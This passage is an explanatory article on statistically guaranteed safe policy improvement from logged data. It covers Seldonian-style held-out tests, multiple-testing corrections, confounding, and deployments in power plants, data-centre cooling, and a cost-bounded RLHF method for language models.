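$$\Pr\big(\text{release and } J_c(\pi_c) > d\big) \;\le\; \Pr\big(J_c(\pi_c) > U\big) \;\le\; \delta.$$

This holds no matter how the algorithm found its candidate, because it didn't use the second part of the log in the search. A badly set Lagrange multiplier or a poor cost estimate may produce a candidate that fails, but it doesn't make the bound less reliable.

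Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the runs for learning and the rest for the test. For the two-speed machine, that leaves 4 fast steps for learning and 16 for the test. In 66% of logs, none of the 4 causes a breakage, and the plug-in planner proposes the always-fast policy. Even if none of the other 16 causes a breakage, the 95% upper limit on the breakage rate is 0.17, which puts the bound on the policy's cost at 1.7, so the policy fails the test. The planner went over budget with 39% of logs without the test and never does with it, but only about one log in ten then leads to a release.

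The algorithm can improve these odds by choosing a candidate that is likely to pass. Thomas and colleagues use the first part of the log to predict the bound each policy would get in the test, then pick the policy with the best estimated reward among those they expect to pass. A candidate that runs the machine fast 14% of the time would pass with 79% of logs. It earns 11.4, only slightly more than the behaviour policy, which earns 11 by running fast 10% of the time. With ten times as much data, a candidate that runs fast 30% of the time would pass about three times in four and earn 13. The even mixture would almost always fail, no matter how long the log is, because its true cost equals the budget and leaves no room for a confidence margin.

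*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) builds candidate policies that can abstain from some decisions, and fills in those decisions with the existing policy before testing. Each candidate therefore departs from current practice only where it doesn't abstain.

The fallback policy also needs to be safe. The inequality above counts "no solution found" as a success, but an existing policy that is already over budget will stay over budget if it is kept. The designer then needs a separate fallback, such as shutting the machine down or always running it slow.

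With $\delta = 0.05$, an infeasible candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, but more than 5% of released policies may be infeasible. Suppose 100 designers each test one candidate, and 90 of the candidates are infeasible. On average, up to 4.5 of those may pass. If half of the 10 feasible candidates also pass, nearly half of the released policies could exceed their budgets. A good learning algorithm is therefore still important, even though the test's error limit doesn't depend on it.

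### Evidence from simulations

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to compute the bound from importance-weighted returns. The strictest uses a concentration inequality from their earlier paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, need less data but are only approximate.

Their main example was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 50 logged runs, no policy change passed the strict bound. A change could pass with 900 runs, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation to avoid overfitting the candidate to the first part of the log. With 5,000 runs, all three methods found an optimal policy.

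Thomas and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure, using each approved policy to collect more data. The procedure wrongly approved policies less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, and never in a small grid world or in an advertising problem built from a large company's data. These rates are far below the permitted 5%, but the experiments tested reward, and costs are harder to test in one respect.

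Importance sampling usually gives too low an estimate when the log is short or lacks some of the policy's actions. An underestimate makes a test of reward stricter but a test of cost more lenient. One remedy is to define a reward equal to the largest possible cost minus the actual cost, and put a lower bound on that reward. Missing actions then count as having the largest possible cost, although the test will reject more good policies.

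Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the idea from policies to machine learning in general. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and sets an acceptable probability of it, and the algorithm must keep the probability of that behaviour within the limit. In a UMass Amherst announcement, Thomas gives the example of diabetes treatment, where a user could define dangerously low blood sugar as the behaviour to avoid.

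### Testing more than one candidate

The inequality covers a single test of one candidate policy. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a designer tests two policies on the same data and releases whichever passes, the chance of error can reach $2\delta$. A designer whose policy fails the test, and who then changes the network size and tries again on the same data, is also testing a second policy.

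The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates, as the cautious planner did for its ten fast settings. Suppose the machine has many fast settings, and each candidate mixes one of them half and half with slow. To pass at 95% confidence, a single candidate needs at least 29 held-out steps of its fast setting without a breakage. The correction raises that number slowly as the number of candidates grows.

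| Candidates tested | Permitted error for each | Breakage-free steps each one needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 57 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 94 |

Testing only one candidate also has a drawback. *CSPI-MT* (2024) notes that when data are noisy, the single policy chosen on the first part of the log often fails the test, so the existing policy stays in place. It therefore tests several candidates, using bounds designed to hold for all of them at once. This kind of correction can be worthwhile if the designer can't predict which candidate will pass.

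*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses false discovery rate control, a looser correction that limits the expected share of mistakes among the policies that pass, rather than the chance of any mistake. This suits a designer who will release many policies and can tolerate a few bad ones, but it is a weak basis for releasing one policy that could cause a serious accident.

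Testing a policy against several budgets is easier than testing several candidate policies. The split-and-test method in *SNPL* (2025) releases a policy only if it passes on every outcome the designer wants to protect, and otherwise returns the existing policy. A candidate that exceeds one budget can pass only if the bound for that budget is wrong, so adding budgets doesn't raise the chance of a wrong release, though it does make a good candidate more likely to fail.

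The risk of approving a bad policy also adds up over repeated rounds. Thomas and colleagues first stated that if each round's chance of approving a bad policy is at most $\delta$, the chance of approving at least one over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. For ten rounds at 5%, the limit is 50% instead of 10%. Keeping the total at 5% would require a limit of 0.5% per round.

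### What the held-out data cannot show

Both parts of the log come from the same source, so comparing them won't reveal an error that affects the whole log. A hidden cause can produce such an error. Suppose that a drug harms 2% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones, and that half of all patients are frail. Doctors can see frailty but don't record it, and they give 90% of the doses to robust patients. The recorded rate of harm is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 4.8%. A policy that gives the drug to everyone would harm 16%. More records would bring the confidence bound closer to 4.8%, making the designer more confident in an estimate that is too low.

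Medical records are prone to this problem because clinicians act on much that they never write down. Thomas and colleagues note, however, that their method still works when part of the state is hidden, provided that policies choose actions based only on the recorded observations. Logs from an automatic controller can meet this condition, since engineers can record everything the controller used, but it is much harder to know whether a human operator's logs do.

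Conditions can also change after the log ends. Suppose the owner deploys the policy that runs the machine fast 30% of the time. Its cost is 0.3 at the original breakage rate of 0.1, but if wear raises that rate above 0.167, the policy exceeds the budget of 0.5. The test's margin is meant to allow for sampling error, but it also gives some protection against change.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) handles environments that change over time by testing a candidate policy's expected future performance instead of its past performance. The designer then collects new data with the latest approved policy, searches for another candidate, and repeats the test. This method can account for a steady trend, but it would not anticipate a sudden change with no precedent in the data.

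Nor can a test detect a harm that the cost function omits, such as the fumes from the machine's third setting.

### Power plants and a data centre

Engineers have deployed controllers trained on logs without relying on this kind of test alone. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that advises operators of coal-fired power plants. The paper states the problem as a CMDP with a limit on expected discounted cost. The reward combines combustion efficiency with lower nitrogen oxide emissions, and the cost combines violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature, with weights chosen by experts.

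The data for each plant covered one to two years of readings from more than 700 sensors, which gave one to two million records after processing. Older records were left out because equipment had changed or worn out. Some parts of a plant are too hot for sensors, so the recorded state was incomplete.

DeepThermal learns a simulator from the log and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated data. It discards simulated steps where small changes in the input greatly change the prediction, and reduces the reward for steps unlike those in the log. Before the trials, Zhan and colleagues checked that the simulator predicted plant data more accurately than four standard models. They report no statistical test of the policy's cost before release.

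The main safeguard was the operator, who decides what to change after seeing the current and recommended setting for each control on a screen that marks large differences in colour. In tests at one plant, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points in about an hour at three loads. At a second plant, the largest gains were between 0.51 and 0.65 points. Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four plants that use the system.

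These results show that a policy learned offline can give useful advice, but they are weak evidence that the policy meets a cost budget. The trials lasted only an hour or two and compared efficiency before and after the advice, without a control group. The paper reports the largest gain but no measured discounted cost. Operators could ignore bad advice, so the safe operation was partly due to them.

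Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let a learned policy directly control the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units in a commercial data centre. The logs were limited and covered few kinds of behaviour because conventional controllers had produced them. The method therefore adds knowledge of physics, including the rule that the underlying laws stay the same if time runs backwards.

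During 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy, and the paper reports no violation of the safety or operating limits. This is much stronger evidence than a one-hour trial. But if violations occurred at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would only rule out rates above about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. The system also subtracts a penalty from the reward as temperatures approach and pass their thresholds, with weights that the designers chose, instead of setting a budget for expected discounted cost.

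Evidence of this quality is still unusual. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier report of a 40% saving at Google was criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### A cost limit for language models

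*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the split-and-test method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Chittepu and colleagues train two such preference models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness.

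HC-RLHF first trains the language model to maximise reward while keeping an inflated estimate of its average cost below a threshold. The inflation makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows, which computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost for held-out prompts. If the bound is too high, the method returns "no solution found", and the developer may go back to the original model.

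With a permitted error of 10%, HC-RLHF produced no unsafe model in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That result puts a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just enough to support the claim that it is within 10%. But every candidate passed, so these trials are no evidence that the test rejects unsafe models. In a separate experiment with only one trial at each of five increasingly strict thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a test, missed the two strictest.

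The objective has the same form as a CMDP's, but the problem has only one step. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the only action, so there are no transitions and the discount factor has no effect. A language model that takes a series of actions with lasting consequences would require the full CMDP.

The test also avoids the main difficulty of offline evaluation, which is estimating the candidate's behaviour from another model's responses. A developer can have the candidate answer the held-out prompts in private, where a harmful response reaches nobody, and score its answers. But the human judgements are still offline data. The cost model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and may misjudge responses unlike those in the set.

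A more basic problem is that the comparisons used to train the cost model don't determine which score should count as zero, so the threshold has no fixed meaning. The model predicts which of two responses people will consider more harmful using only the difference between their scores, and adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so their test can put a precise bound on the average score even though the data don't determine where zero should be.

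Since scores can be negative, harmless responses can also offset harmful ones. If 20% of responses score 8 and the rest score −4, the average is −1.6, which meets a limit of zero.

Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a separate judge on 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of comparisons, less harmless in 29%, and tied in the rest. This suggests that the extra caution in training helps, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reword requests to evade detection.

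### Simulators, pilots and staged release

A designer who can relax the offline restriction slightly has better options. A simulator lets the policy run without harming anyone, but one fitted to the log, like DeepThermal's, has the same gaps as the log. A simulator built from physics can fill some of those gaps, but Zhan and colleagues object that simulators of data-centre cooling take great effort to calibrate and still differ from reality. They built a small physical test room instead, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because violations were unacceptable in the commercial data centre. Such a room can reveal serious faults early, but with only one cooling unit it can't show how eleven units affect one another.

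A limited pilot on the real system measures the policy's cost directly. For the machine policy that runs fast 30% of the time, a pilot of about 530 steps would contain 160 fast steps, while the original behaviour policy would need 1,600 held-out steps to provide as many. The pilot also reflects present conditions and removes the bias from an operator's unrecorded reasons for choosing an action. However, it would cause about 16 breakages, which may be acceptable for a machine but not for a ship.

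*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports such trials at a university and a commercial building. The team started with less than a year of logs from a rule-based controller. Many of the controller's settings had never changed, and models trained on these logs often made predictions that didn't depend on the actions at all. Their prediction errors were still small because the state alone was enough to predict the outcomes in that controller's data, so an ordinary check on held-out data would not have revealed the fault.

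The team therefore had each model predict the effect of changes such as moving a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predictions with what engineers expected. During the trials, the learned controller added a margin for uncertainty to its predictions and discarded actions that would then break a limit. The building's management system checked every action and could change it before passing it on.

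The learned controller and the old one alternated daily for three months at each site, so both faced similar weather and demand, which a before-and-after comparison cannot ensure. The learned controller saved 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other, and kept to most of the limits about as often as the old controller. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, which the team then revised with the building managers. The managers could easily recognise a violation but found it hard to list every constraint in advance, so the trials also helped to define the constraints.

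The controller also retrained every day on the data it had just produced, so its success is only weak evidence that learning from a fixed log would work. Thomas and colleagues found a similar benefit from new data in Mountain Car. A single round of learning from 200 runs gave an average reward of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated rounds using 200 runs in total gave between 0.7 and 0.86, because each approved policy collected better data for the next.

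A staged release uses this effect while limiting the harm at each stage. The machine's owner could raise the share of fast steps from 10% to 14%, collect more data, test again and continue only if the bound allows it. For a guarantee over the whole process, the permitted error must cover every stage.

The stages must also be long enough for harm to appear. Luo and colleagues excluded the order in which chillers switch on and off from their trials because its effects take weeks to develop, and alternating controllers every day could not have shown which one caused them.
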